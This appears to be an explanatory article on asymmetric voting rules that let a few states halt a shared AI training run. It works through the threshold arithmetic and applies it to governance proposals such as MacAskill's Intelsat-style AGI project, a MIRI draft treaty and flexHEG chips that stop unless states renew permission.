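# Asymmetric quorums that make halting AI training easier than continuing it

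## How halt and continue thresholds work

An asymmetric quorum is a voting rule that lets a small part of a group stop an activity but requires the consent of a larger part to continue or restart it. A few researchers have suggested such rules for training powerful AI models. No government or company has built one for AI, but missile squadrons, industrial plants, sanctions regimes and blockchain finance all have working versions.

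Suppose five countries share one training run, the computation that turns data into a working model, often over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The run produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. During the run, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from which training can resume after an interruption. Each country is a custodian, meaning that it holds one vote, or one cryptographic key, over the run. The number of custodians, n, is therefore five.

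The custodians' agreement has to set two numbers. The halt threshold, h, is how many custodians must act together to stop the run. The continue threshold, m, is how many must consent for the run to continue or resume. If three of the five can stop the run and three can resume it, the rule is symmetric. If h is smaller than m, for example two to stop and four to resume, the rule is an asymmetric quorum.

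The case for making h small depends on how one weighs two kinds of error. A false halt is a stop that no danger justified, including one caused by a fault or by a custodian failing to answer. A missed halt is a failure to stop when the danger was real. Lowering h makes missed halts rarer but false halts more common. A false halt leaves chips idle and wastes running time, and those losses can be estimated in money. A missed halt might do harm that nobody can repair. People who think that harm far outweighs the losses from a false halt will want a low h, while people who worry mainly about a rival outside the agreement pulling ahead during a needless stop will want a higher one. The arithmetic below limits which combinations of h and m the five countries can have, but it does not settle that disagreement.

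The country where a data center is located is its host. A host can take control of the site in violation of the agreed voting rule, which is called a seizure. The rule restrains a host only as far as the mechanisms that enforce it do.

### Stop commands and expiring permits

Engineers can make a training run stoppable in two ways. A stop command halts a run that would otherwise continue. An expiring permit is a signed permission that runs out after a set time, so the run stops unless enough custodians renew it. With a seven-day permit, for example, the chips check for a valid signature and stop working on the eighth day if no new one has arrived.

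*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described a licence for individual chips. A small processor on the chip would hold the licence as a signed digital certificate, which a regulator would renew periodically. If the licence expired, the chip would stop or slow down. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) pointed out that such controls reverse the default, because operation ends unless somebody acts to extend it. Process plants have long used a similar idea. Perez noted that in a common fail-safe design, a loss of power or signal moves the plant toward its safe state.

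The two designs respond differently when communication fails, for example because someone cuts a cable or a minister cannot be reached over a weekend. If the design relies on a stop command, the command does not arrive and the run continues, which is a missed halt if the danger was real. If it relies on a permit, the run stops, which is a false halt if there was no danger. An adversary who wants the run to continue only has to block a stop command. Under a permit, the adversary would have to forge m signatures or tamper with the chips to continue the run against the custodians' wishes.

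A stop command takes effect when it arrives, whereas a refusal to renew takes effect only when the current permit expires. If the custodians learn on the second day of a seven-day permit that the model is dangerous, refusing to renew would still let the run continue for five more days. Shorter permits reduce this delay, but they create more chances for a late signature to cause a false halt and give each custodian less time to examine what it is signing. Renewal can also become routine. Perez made the related point that the value of renewable authorisation depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence.

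An agreement could use both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines offline licensing of chips with remote or automatic shutdown of large clusters in its proposed "Compute Pause Button", a global regime for preventing training runs above a set size. With both, the five countries would have a permit that lapses on its own and a stop command they could use before it lapses.

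### How many refusals stop a run

Under expiring permits, the halt threshold follows from the continue threshold. Suppose a renewal takes m signatures out of n, and k custodians refuse to sign. That leaves n − k who might still sign. The renewal fails if n − k is less than m, which is the same as saying that k is greater than n − m. The smallest whole number greater than n − m is n − m + 1. So any n − m + 1 custodians can halt the run by declining to sign:

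h = n − m + 1

For five custodians, m = 3 gives h = 3, m = 4 gives h = 2, and m = 5 gives h = 1. A high m-of-n rule on permits is therefore already an asymmetric quorum, even if the treaty never mentions halting. If four of five members must renew, for example, any two can stop the run.

Under this formula, the two thresholds are equal only when m is (n + 1)/2, which is three for five custodians. They can't be equal when the number of custodians is even. With four custodians and a majority of three needed to renew the permit, two refusals are enough to halt the run. If m is less than a majority, halting becomes harder than continuing. For example, if any two of five custodians could renew the permit, halting would take four refusals, so two custodians could continue the run even if the other three refused.

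The chips cannot distinguish a custodian who objects from one whose office has lost power, because in both cases a signature is missing. Under a five-of-five rule, each custodian therefore has a veto and is also a single point of failure.

### When a halt holds

Stop commands seem to offer more freedom, because the agreement can set h and m separately. Any one country may stop the run, say, and resumption takes four. The difficulty comes after the halt. If h custodians have stopped the run, n − h others remain, and they can restart it on their own whenever n − h is at least m. A halt therefore holds against the other custodians only if n − h is smaller than m, or

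h + m > n

| Rule for five custodians | h + m | Position after the smallest possible halt |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may stop, four can resume | 5 | The other four can restart: a delay |
| Any one may stop, all five must resume | 6 | The other four cannot restart: a veto |
| Any two may stop, three can resume | 5 | The other three can restart: a delay |
| Any two may stop, four can resume | 6 | The other three cannot restart |
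| Any three may stop, three can resume | 6 | The other two cannot restart |

If any one of five partners can halt training but any four can resume it, a lone partner can only pause training when the other four want to continue. One proposal for a multinational AI project would give every founding member a kill switch. Whether that switch amounts to a veto or only a delay likewise depends on the rule for resuming.

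A delay can still be useful. Under the one-and-four rule, a lone objector can use the pause to show its evidence and try to win over a second country. If two of the five countries refuse to sign, the remaining three cannot reach the four signatures needed to continue. The pause lasts only until the other four sign, which might take minutes if their keys are prepared. To give the objector enough time, an agreement would need a minimum waiting period. It would also need a limit on repeated stops, since a custodian who could stop the run again after every restart could turn the delay into a veto.

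The smallest h for which a halt lasts is n − m + 1. A permit rule always sets h at this number, so a refusal lasts as long as the refusers maintain it. Stop commands allow a lower h, but a halt backed by fewer than n − m + 1 members lasts only until the others restart the run. If the five countries want one member to be able to stop the run for good, they would have to give that member a veto over resumption, which it could also use to obstruct the others.

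Any group large enough to resume the run must include at least h + m − n of the custodians who stopped it, so at least that many must change their minds. For the rules in the table that hold, that number is one. If three custodians can stop the run and four can resume it, the number is two.

A low h also weakens security. Perez observed that distributing the authority to stop creates more opportunities to impersonate someone who holds it. When any one of five keys can halt the run, a thief needs to steal only the least well-guarded one. The damage from a forged halt is limited if the country whose key was stolen can still use it, because that country can sign with the others to resume the run, even when all five signatures are required. If the country had ordered the halt itself, it could keep the run stopped by withholding its signature.

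### The overlap rule in replicated databases

Computer scientists reached the same inequality while working on a different problem. Gifford (1979), in *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data*, considered a file with copies on several machines, any of which might be offline. Each copy has some number of votes. Reading the file takes a quorum of r votes and writing to it takes a quorum of w, and r + w must exceed the total number of votes. Two groups whose votes add up to more than the total must share a member, so every read quorum includes at least one copy from the latest write, which the reader can identify by its version number. According to All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2012), Gifford's paper was the first to describe overlapping quorums.

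If "halt" replaces "read" and "resume" replaces "write", the condition becomes h + m > n. This means at least one custodian that joined the halt must also agree to resume.

Gifford worked out an example that comes close to "any one may stop, all must resume". Three machines hold one vote each, and a read needs one vote (r = 1) while a write needs all three (w = 3). This setting suits something like a system directory, which users read constantly and seldom change. If each machine is unavailable 1% of the time, a read fails about once in a million attempts, because all three machines must be down together. A write fails about 3% of the time, because one absent machine is enough. If the machines were custodians, with reads as halts and writes as resumptions, someone would almost always be reachable to halt the run, but about one attempt in thirty to resume it would stall because a signature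 was missing. With five custodians who must all sign, about 5% of attempts to resume would stall, and if four signatures were enough, about 0.1% would.

Those numbers come from multiplying separate probabilities, which is valid only if absences are unrelated. That is a fair approximation for machines on different networks but a poor one for governments, because a war or major network failure could make several custodians unavailable at once. The numbers also cover only availability, and a country that can be reached may still be unwilling to press the button.

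Gifford's scheme also allows unequal votes. In another of his examples, one machine has two votes and two machines have one each, with r = 2 and w = 3. A treaty with the same votes and thresholds would let one large power stop the run alone, or two smaller ones stop it together. Resuming would require the large power, since the other two have only two votes between them. With weighted votes, h and m count votes instead of countries, and the inequality stays the same. Real negotiations would probably produce something similar, because states that supply most of the chips are unlikely to accept the same number of votes as states that supply few.

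Unlike a machine in the overlap, which reports its version number mechanically, a government in the overlap decides whether to agree to a restart. The inequality guarantees that at least one government that helped stop the run has agreed to restart it, but not that it had a good reason. It may have agreed because the danger has passed or because its partners threatened it.

### Splitting a key

An agreement on thresholds needs something to enforce it, and for the continue threshold, secret sharing can do this directly. It splits a cryptographic key so that any m of n holders can rebuild it, while fewer than m learn nothing. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) does this with curves. In a three-of-five split, the secret number s is built into a parabola, y = s + ax + bx², with a and b chosen at random. Each custodian receives the height of the curve at one point, from x = 1 to x = 5. Three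 points determine a parabola, so any three custodians can reconstruct it and read off s at x = 0. Two points leave every possible value of s equally likely, provided the calculation uses whole numbers and keeps only remainders after division by a suitable prime. For a general m, the curve has degree m − 1.

The five countries could encrypt each checkpoint and split the key this way, so that resuming from a checkpoint would mathematically require m shares. The method does much less for halting, because the chips work on readable weights during training, and withholding a key share doesn't affect a computation that is already running. Each restart also creates a weak point, because a machine has to assemble the key. In Shamir's example of a device that signs company cheques, the device builds a temporary copy of the key and then destroys it. If the machine in the host's data center kept its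 copy instead, the host could open that checkpoint again without asking anyone.

Shamir recommended n = 2m − 1 for robust key management. With five shares and m = 3, the owners can lose two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who obtains two of the others learns nothing. This is the symmetric rule, and every step toward asymmetry gives up some protection against loss. If recovery requires four of the five shares, the custodians can lose only one. If it requires all five, they can lose none. Unlike a vote against resuming, which can be reversed, a country's deletion of its share would then make the checkpoint permanently unreadable.

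Shamir also noted that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto that can paralyse the group. Suitable values of m and n let a large enough majority act while giving, in Shamir's words, "any sufficiently large minority the power to block it". The smallest such minority has n − m + 1 members.

### Votes and vetoes in AI governance

Sastry and colleagues set out the idea in a short passage on what they called multiparty control. Several parties, or a governing third party, would control a "start switch" for large training runs. Digital "votes" and "vetoes" would determine how anyone may use large amounts of computing power. In their version, chips would start processing a workload only after all parties had cryptographically signed it. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold the control rights. As precedent, they cited the locks on nuclear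 weapons that need more than one authorised person to open.

In the terms used here, that is a rule with m = n, so any one party can prevent a run from starting. But a signature given once at the start does not let a party stop the run if trouble appears in the sixth week. The periodically renewed licences described in the same paper would solve this problem, and a later proposal combines the two ideas in chips that stop unless states renew permission.

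Sastry and colleagues called their own suggestion speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It could spread power by making it harder for a lone actor to take steps with enormous consequences for others, but it could also give great power to every party with a veto. They cited earlier cases in which well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto had blocked desirable progress, sometimes toward the policy's own aims. The warning applies most strongly at h = 1, where one government could hold up the run to extract an unrelated concession and the other four could not overrule it. At h = 2, that government would need a second one to join it.

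Sastry and colleagues also raised a problem that affects every threshold. A custodian needs to know what the run is doing to vote sensibly, but the relevant details may be commercially or personally sensitive. They suggested carefully limiting what voters see and researching zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about a run without revealing the data behind it. Until something like that works, a custodian with a veto but little information has to consent or refuse without knowing enough to judge the run.

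*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and put those above 10^22 under monitoring. A party that discovers a run above the designated thresholds must halt it and report it to the treaty's Coalition Technical Body. The run may resume only if that body approves and no member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, vetoes the decision. This is an asymmetric quorum because one party can halt a run without a vote, though only a run within its reach, which will usually mean one on its own soil.

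Other parts of the draft balance halting and continuing differently. Before any monitored run begins, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, so either can block it. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can order a pause. But council members can veto the body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses. As written, either the United States or China could cancel the order, so stopping a run this way would require as much agreement as letting it continue. The drafters may not have intended this, as they present the text as illustrative and leave many details to later annexes. The technical body's head can also change the computing thresholds immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. One official can therefore impose a month's delay,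 which either council member can prevent from being extended.

Laws in force barely address halt and continue thresholds. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks, and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only three of the seven apply to systems in operation. The count depends somewhat on what Perez included, since thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots. California's S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run itself, was vetoed in September 2024.

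None of the forty instruments gives a complete account of when operation may resume, and Perez found none that states who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. This finding does not depend on the count. There was no such rule to follow in June 2026, when a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the bypass that prompted the order and the government had validated the fix, though no statute required those steps.

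Perez proposed that emergency stop orders state the conditions for resumption and name who may certify that they are met. The orders would also expire after a short period unless they were shown again to be necessary and the authority renewed them. The work of renewal would therefore fall on whoever wants the system to stay stopped, whereas with an expiring training permit it falls on whoever wants the run to continue.

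## The Intelsat-for-AGI proposal, with a kill switch for every founding member

The proposal to give each founder of a multinational AI project a kill switch comes from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very capable AI, published it on 26 January 2026. MacAskill called the note work in progress from a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue. He expected many of the specifics to be wrong but included them to give readers something definite to criticise.

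MacAskill used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He modelled the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

### Votes, switches and keys

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the chip supply chain. The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would ban frontier training runs outside it. Other countries, including China, could join later.

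Votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from frontier training of their own, and later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could also buy equity, but without votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the plan is more feasible and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy if other countries have real influence over only a few decisions and the United States runs the project day to day.

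The plan adds two physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to the data centers' kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt the weights. Forethought intends both safeguards to guard against American defection, such as the United States taking full control of the data centers after creating AGI.

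That is a different purpose from stopping a run because the model looks dangerous. MacAskill also wanted the project to be able to slow down for safety, and thought that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. But pausing would be an ordinary project decision, and the United States controls those.

### Who could use the switch

The note does not say whether one leader could use the switch alone. The most natural reading of "access" is that any one of them could, so h = 1, but it could also mean that each leader has a part in some joint procedure. The switch's stated purpose rules out a procedure that requires all nine founders or an ordinary vote, because the United States could then prevent its use against itself. Some group of founders without the United States must therefore be able to halt the run, which leaves h anywhere between one and eight. Since decryption takes six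 founders, a halt needs the support of at least four to outlast the objections of the rest, and one founder acting alone, such as Canada, could only delay the run.

A switch that nine governments can operate may also conflict with the project's security. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examined a project run by the US government alone and recommended cutting its data centers off from outside networks. She noted that this would rule out a remote shutdown device, so even the president would have to order a halt through a designated person inside the project. MacAskill also calls for very strong information security in his project. If its data centers were isolated in the same way, Canada's prime minister would need a trusted official at every site, including those in the United States. Keeping a network connection open for each government's switch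 would avoid this but give attackers nine more routes to try.

### A halt by Canada

Suppose one founder can act alone and the switch pauses the run without damaging anything. Canadian officials come to believe the United States is preparing to take over the project, and they stop the run at every site. The length of the pause depends on what a restart requires, and the note has no rule for restarts.

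The note's list of major decisions does not include resuming a run. The main text lists the AI's fundamental goals and constraints, releases of weights, and deployment. A draft treaty in the appendix adds several more, including the choice of developer, amendments to the treaty and "enforcement" of the project's agreements. All other decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could apparently vote to restart the run as soon as Canada had stopped it. Canada could press the switch again, since the note sets no limit on its use, but the American majority might then vote to take away Canada's access.

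Canada could argue that it was enforcing the agreement, and that ending an act of enforcement is a major decision. The argument would be weaker if Canada had stopped the run because the model seemed unsafe. The founders could settle the point in the project's responsible scaling policy, a set of rules tying further development to safety measures. The draft treaty requires such a policy and a supermajority of votes to approve it.

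The encryption rule gives Canada a better chance. If the switch only suspends the computation, readable weights might remain in the chips' memory, and a host could continue training without anyone's key. But if the switch also clears the memory, and the project keeps its checkpoints encrypted, restarting requires six founders. Canada's eight partners can supply those six unless at least three of them also refuse.

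| What a restart requires | Who could restart after Canada's halt | Who could keep the run stopped if the United States wanted to resume |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary decision | The United States alone | Nobody |
| Decryption | Any six of the other eight founders | Canada and any three others |
| A major decision, under the main text | The United States, at least five other founders and enough further votes to reach two-thirds | Canada and any three others, or possibly Canada alone |
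| A major decision, under the draft treaty | The United States with about 15 percentage points of votes from other countries | Countries with more than a third of the votes |

Canada might be able to block a major decision alone because the nine founders together have 67% of the votes, barely more than two-thirds. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each has about 1.9%. Without Canada, the other eight founders would have about 65% and would need at least one country outside the founding group to reach two-thirds.

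The draft treaty is much less favourable to Canada. It omits the rule that six founders must agree and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could in principle get the votes it needed from the 33% of equity outside the founding group, and restart a run that all eight other founders wanted stopped. It might have enough votes alone if companies bought the whole 23% on offer and the project counted only voting equity, because it would then have 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5%. MacAskill probably did not intend this, since he gave the American share of votes as 52%, but he did not say how to count non-voting equity.

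The voting and decryption rules can also conflict. Suppose the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea join Canada in refusing to decrypt the checkpoint. The United States has the votes to order a restart, but it and its four remaining partners hold only five parts of the key and need six. The note doesn't oblige a founder to hand over its part after losing a vote. Conversely, each founder counts once for decryption regardless of its equity, so six of the other eight could open the weights without the United States. American negotiators might object to that as strongly as to the kill switches.

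The number of founders needed for a restart also depends on how the project divides the weights. A comment under *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, another report in Forethought's series, suggested distributing encrypted chunks of the weights among the founders to limit the spread of the technology. If each founder had a different chunk and nobody kept a spare, a restart would need all nine chunks, and Canada could block it alone. MacAskill suggested Shamir's secret sharing, or something similar, with which any six parts would be enough.

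The draft treaty includes neither the kill switches nor the encryption. If the founders signed it as written, both safeguards would presumably depend on ordinary decisions of the project, and the United States could vote to remove them. Writing them into the treaty would protect them better, because amendments are major decisions.

### Pausing and destroying

The note also leaves open whether the switch would pause the data centers or destroy their chips. A pause suits a halt over safety concerns, because if Canada turns out to be wrong, the project loses only some running time and any work done since the last checkpoint. But a pause is a weaker defence against an American takeover, because the chips would remain intact on American soil.

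Destruction fits the stated purpose better, since no vote can bring the chips back. Saved copies of the weights might survive, but using them would require other chips. However, with h = 1, one mistaken government, or one thief with its credentials, could destroy all of the project's hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the hardware for a leading computing cluster would cost about $21 billion in 2028, and cited other forecasts that were far higher. MacAskill's project would be larger still, as he wanted training runs perhaps three or ten times the size of those that would otherwise take place.

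The founders could reduce this risk by setting separate thresholds. For example, any one founder might be able to pause the run, while destroying the chips would take four. Four founders can also block decryption, so a group large enough to destroy the chips could keep the surviving weights locked.

### The variant in which members destroy their own chips

In a footnote to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (Effective Altruism Forum version), MacAskill wrote that the US plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the kill switches. He described a "more palatable variant", which he credited to Lukas Finnveden. Each founding member would own a specific fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its chips at any time if it thought other countries were breaking the agreement.

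Limiting each member's switch to its own chips is easier for the United States to accept than a shared switch, because no other government could destroy American chips. It also puts most of the loss from a false alarm on the country that raised it. Canada, for example, would think carefully before destroying chips it had paid for, whereas a shared switch would let it impose most of the loss on its partners.

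The drawback is that Canada could no longer stop the run. MacAskill did not say what fraction of the chips each country would own. Suppose the United States owns half and the other eight split the rest equally, so that Canada has 6.25%. If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, and engineers can redistribute the work, a run with 100 days left would take about 107 if Canada destroyed its chips and 200 if all eight did. If ownership instead followed the founders' equity, the United States would own about 78% of the chips, and the run would take only about 129 days even if the other eight destroyed all of theirs. Under either division, no group that excludes the United States could halt the run.

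The United States would therefore keep at least half the chips, along with any readable weights on them. It might also keep the developers, since the companies MacAskill named as possible contractors (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are American or American-owned. In the case he worried about, where the United States takes over after AGI exists, its partners would deny it their share of the chips by destroying them, but it could continue with a working model and the remaining chips.

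The variant would be more effective if the other founders owned some of the chips inside the United States, because destroying those chips would reduce what the United States could seize in a takeover. But those founders would have to trust that the destruction mechanism still worked in a building under American control. Encrypting the weights would matter more than under the original plan, since the surviving chips could run the model as soon as somebody loaded unencrypted weights onto them.

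The other founders might also refuse to replace what they had destroyed. MacAskill listed withholding chips and the lithography machines that print them among the threats for bringing the United States into the project. An embargo could slow American rebuilding and expansion, though it would not stop the chips already installed.

### Responses to the proposal

When Forethought's note appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the voting rules would create a "permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes". The reader argued that the United States could make most decisions against everyone else's opposition, and that the Five Eyes could make the major ones with 67% of the votes. The first point is correct. The second is wrong because 67% is the combined share of all nine founders. The Five Eyes would have about 60% if the smaller founders' shares were equal. They are also only five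 founders, and the main text requires six.

The same reader saw little reason for other countries to join, since China would want more say and Europe is increasingly wary of the United States. MacAskill answered in the note that the alternative might be an American project that shut them out. But if they would rather join without kill switches than be shut out, the United States has little need to concede the switches. MacAskill suggested that the other countries form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, which would improve their chances of getting kill switches.

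A second reader liked the comparison with Intelsat but asked what the project could learn from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. That reader thought the plan failed because the race it was meant to prevent had already begun, and that the United States and China now seem to be in a similar race. A third thought MacAskill worried too much about concentrating power in an international project, because one private company might pull ahead of the others anyway. None of the three discussed the kill switches or the rule for decryption.

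In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom favours keeping AGI development in companies that investors around the world could buy into. He argued that this would be more practical and more inclusive than projects modelled on Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. His argument applies to Intelsat-style projects in general, however their founders might stop a training run.

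MacAskill himself has become less sure of the idea since first drafting the note. He now thinks it more likely that any feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would be fairly muted, and that commercial incentives would lead companies to make their systems safe. Either would weaken the case for an international project, with or without the kill switches.

### Stopping powers in other plans

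Abecassis and colleagues proposed a multinational project that would pool the computing power, researchers and data of middle-sized AI powers, without the United States or China. Their outline gives no member its own kill switch. They call for streamlined governance, with oversight by member states and operational freedom for appointed leaders, because slow consensus had hampered some earlier international projects. The omission makes some sense, because MacAskill proposed his switches for a project in which one partner would have half the computing power and a majority of the votes, and the middle powers have no partner of that size. But their plan would concentrate work in fewer core facilities than there are members, so some members would still depend on others to host the work.

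The purely American project that Hastings-Woodhouse described has a more detailed rule for what happens after a halt. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through a single point of contact. They would then have to justify the halt, possibly within an hour, and extending it would require approval from increasingly senior people. If the concern remained unresolved, a board would decide whether to resume. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to present the board with an evidence-based argument that it was safe. A separate rule would require a supermajority of the board before a model could pass certain checkpoints, such as the start of training or its first use inside the project.

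If that approach were adapted to nine countries, Canada could stop the run alone for a short, guaranteed period but would need other founders' support to extend the halt. Hastings-Woodhouse recognised that somebody might use an easy halt for sabotage, and she expected that requiring senior approval after about an hour would limit the damage. Governments would probably need longer than an hour to examine evidence and consult one another, but requiring more support for longer halts would still fill much of the gap in MacAskill's rules.

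AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives stopping powers to rivals instead of partners. In its scenario, called "Plan A", an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. Each country would keep its own data centers. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan would ensure that new computing power could be destroyed if the agreement broke down. One way is to give each side a kill switch over the other's new data centers. Another is to build them in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed and with less risk of starting a world war.

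Under Finnveden's variant, a country can destroy only its own chips, while under Plan A it can destroy its rival's. Plan A therefore gives each side a much stronger threat, but it covers only computing power built after the agreement. The commentary *5 Plan A Scenarios* also favors physical destruction, arguing that blowing up a data center is much easier than detecting that someone on the other side of the world has tampered with the controls on their own chips.

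The kill switches would have to work at the moment the agreement failed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the agreement would pause software progress from about 2030 while the stock of chips kept growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times faster. On that estimate, if the agreement collapsed with the new chips intact, the acceleration would be about 25 times faster in 2033, and about 600 times faster in 2040, than without the build-up.

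## The flexHEG proposal, in which chips stop unless states renew permission

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal for building expiring permits into AI chips. Governments could set up the chips to work only while a group of states kept signing new permits. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research, came up with the concept. ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it, published in April 2025. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argued that withholding a renewal is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the owner could block an order to stop.

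### How the chips would enforce the rules

In the design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small auxiliary computer called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and can block whatever breaks its rules. A rule might limit the computation used to train any one model, or halt training until the model passes a safety test. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the device's secret keys and, optionally, destroys the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues kept this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Governments could therefore stop an unwilling owner's chips only by letting the chips' permission expire.

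The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, its built-in software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the processor would check a new version. The processor stores a list of authorised signers with their public keys. When a file arrives, it computes a short fingerprint of the file and checks each signature against the list, ignoring duplicates and signatures from anyone not listed. Once it has counted k valid signatures, it accepts the update. An update can also change the list of signers or the value of k, so anyone who can gather k signatures can change the voting rules. For example, if an update needed signatures from four of five governments, any four could remove the fifth from the list.

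Operators can deliver signed files by any channel, so the chips don't need an internet connection. This avoids a problem in MacAskill's plan, where isolating the data centers for security might cut off the founders' kill switches. An isolated data center full of flexHEG chips would stop when its permission expired, without receiving any message.

### A ruleset that expires

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed a basic configuration for an international agreement. They called its custodians "approvers" and expected them to be a few major states or blocs. It would work as follows:

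1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys in each guarantee processor.
2. The approvers negotiate a ruleset, and every one of them signs it.
3. Chip owners install the ruleset, which has a limited lifetime, for example three months. A clock inside each device tracks the time remaining.
4. The approvers sign a new ruleset before the old one expires, and owners install that.
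5. If a device has no new ruleset when the old one expires, it locks down or falls back to a restrictive baseline ruleset.

Aarne and Petrie wanted rulesets to expire mainly so that everyone would follow the latest rules. If updates were voluntary, a state could wait until its rivals had installed stricter rules and then be the only one able to do what those rules forbid. The earliest rulesets might last only a month, because engineers would still be finding bugs, and later ones could last longer.

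Aarne and Petrie required every approver's signature to prevent abuse. If a majority could set the rules, several states might slow down a type of chip used mainly by a rival, or pressure a leading state into sharing its technology. They expected major states to insist on a veto for this reason. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. But any stricter rule would need the signature of the approver most tolerant of risk, so that approver decides how strict the rules can become. Adding approvers also slows negotiations, which could be a problem if AI is developing quickly.

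The rulesets expire unless they are renewed. If renewal requires all n signatures, the halt threshold is one, because any signatory can stop the chips by refusing to sign. European Union sanctions similarly lapse if a single member refuses to renew them.

This kind of halt is slow because the chips could run for almost three months after an approver decided to refuse renewal. It is also indiscriminate, because every device under the agreement, including the objector's own, locks down when the ruleset expires. Petrie and colleagues described operating licences that could each cover one developer or even one training run, so governments could refuse to renew one without stopping anyone else. Licences could also expire sooner, although Petrie and Aarne noted that very frequent renewals would burden operators. They suggested delivering licences through data diodes, one-way links that let files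 in but no data out.

### An approver that has escaped its own lock

Aarne and Petrie argued against letting any single approver stop all the chips. An approver with that power could threaten to let the ruleset expire unless the others made concessions. Ordinarily, carrying out the threat would hurt the approver too, because its own chips would also lock down.

That restraint disappears if an approver can bypass the lock on its own chips. Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a European bloc, and American engineers have secretly learned to bypass the guarantee processor. When the ruleset comes up for renewal, the United States refuses to sign, perhaps citing safety. Chinese and European chips lock down while American ones keep running.

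This is a serious objection to a halt threshold of one. People usually justify a low threshold by treating a false halt as lost running time, which the partners can tolerate if it helps them avoid a disaster. Here everyone loses running time except the state that caused the halt, which gains a lead over its rivals.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to make extending the rules easier than changing them. All approvers would still have to sign a new ruleset, but some fraction of them, such as a majority, could extend the current one. If the United States refused to sign, China and Europe could extend the old rules and keep using their chips.

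The United States would still have an advantage. China and Europe could not fix the flaw that the Americans were exploiting, or loosen the rules on their own chips to catch up, because either change would need an American signature. Aarne and Petrie warned that a state in this position might become the only one not bound by the rules. They thought even the possibility could make such an agreement unacceptable to key states.

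They judged that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. The chips would produce evidence of how their owners had used them but would not enforce any rules. If China caught the United States cheating, it could abandon the limits at once, without first having to break the locks on its own chips. But under this kind of agreement, China could not stop American chips by refusing to renew their permission to run.

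### Secret extensions

Allowing a few approvers to extend the rules creates another way to cheat. Suppose new evidence of danger persuades all three blocs to sign stricter rules, but one signature is enough to extend the old ones. China could adopt the stricter rules in public while secretly signing an extension for some of its data centers. The chips there would have a valid signature and could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

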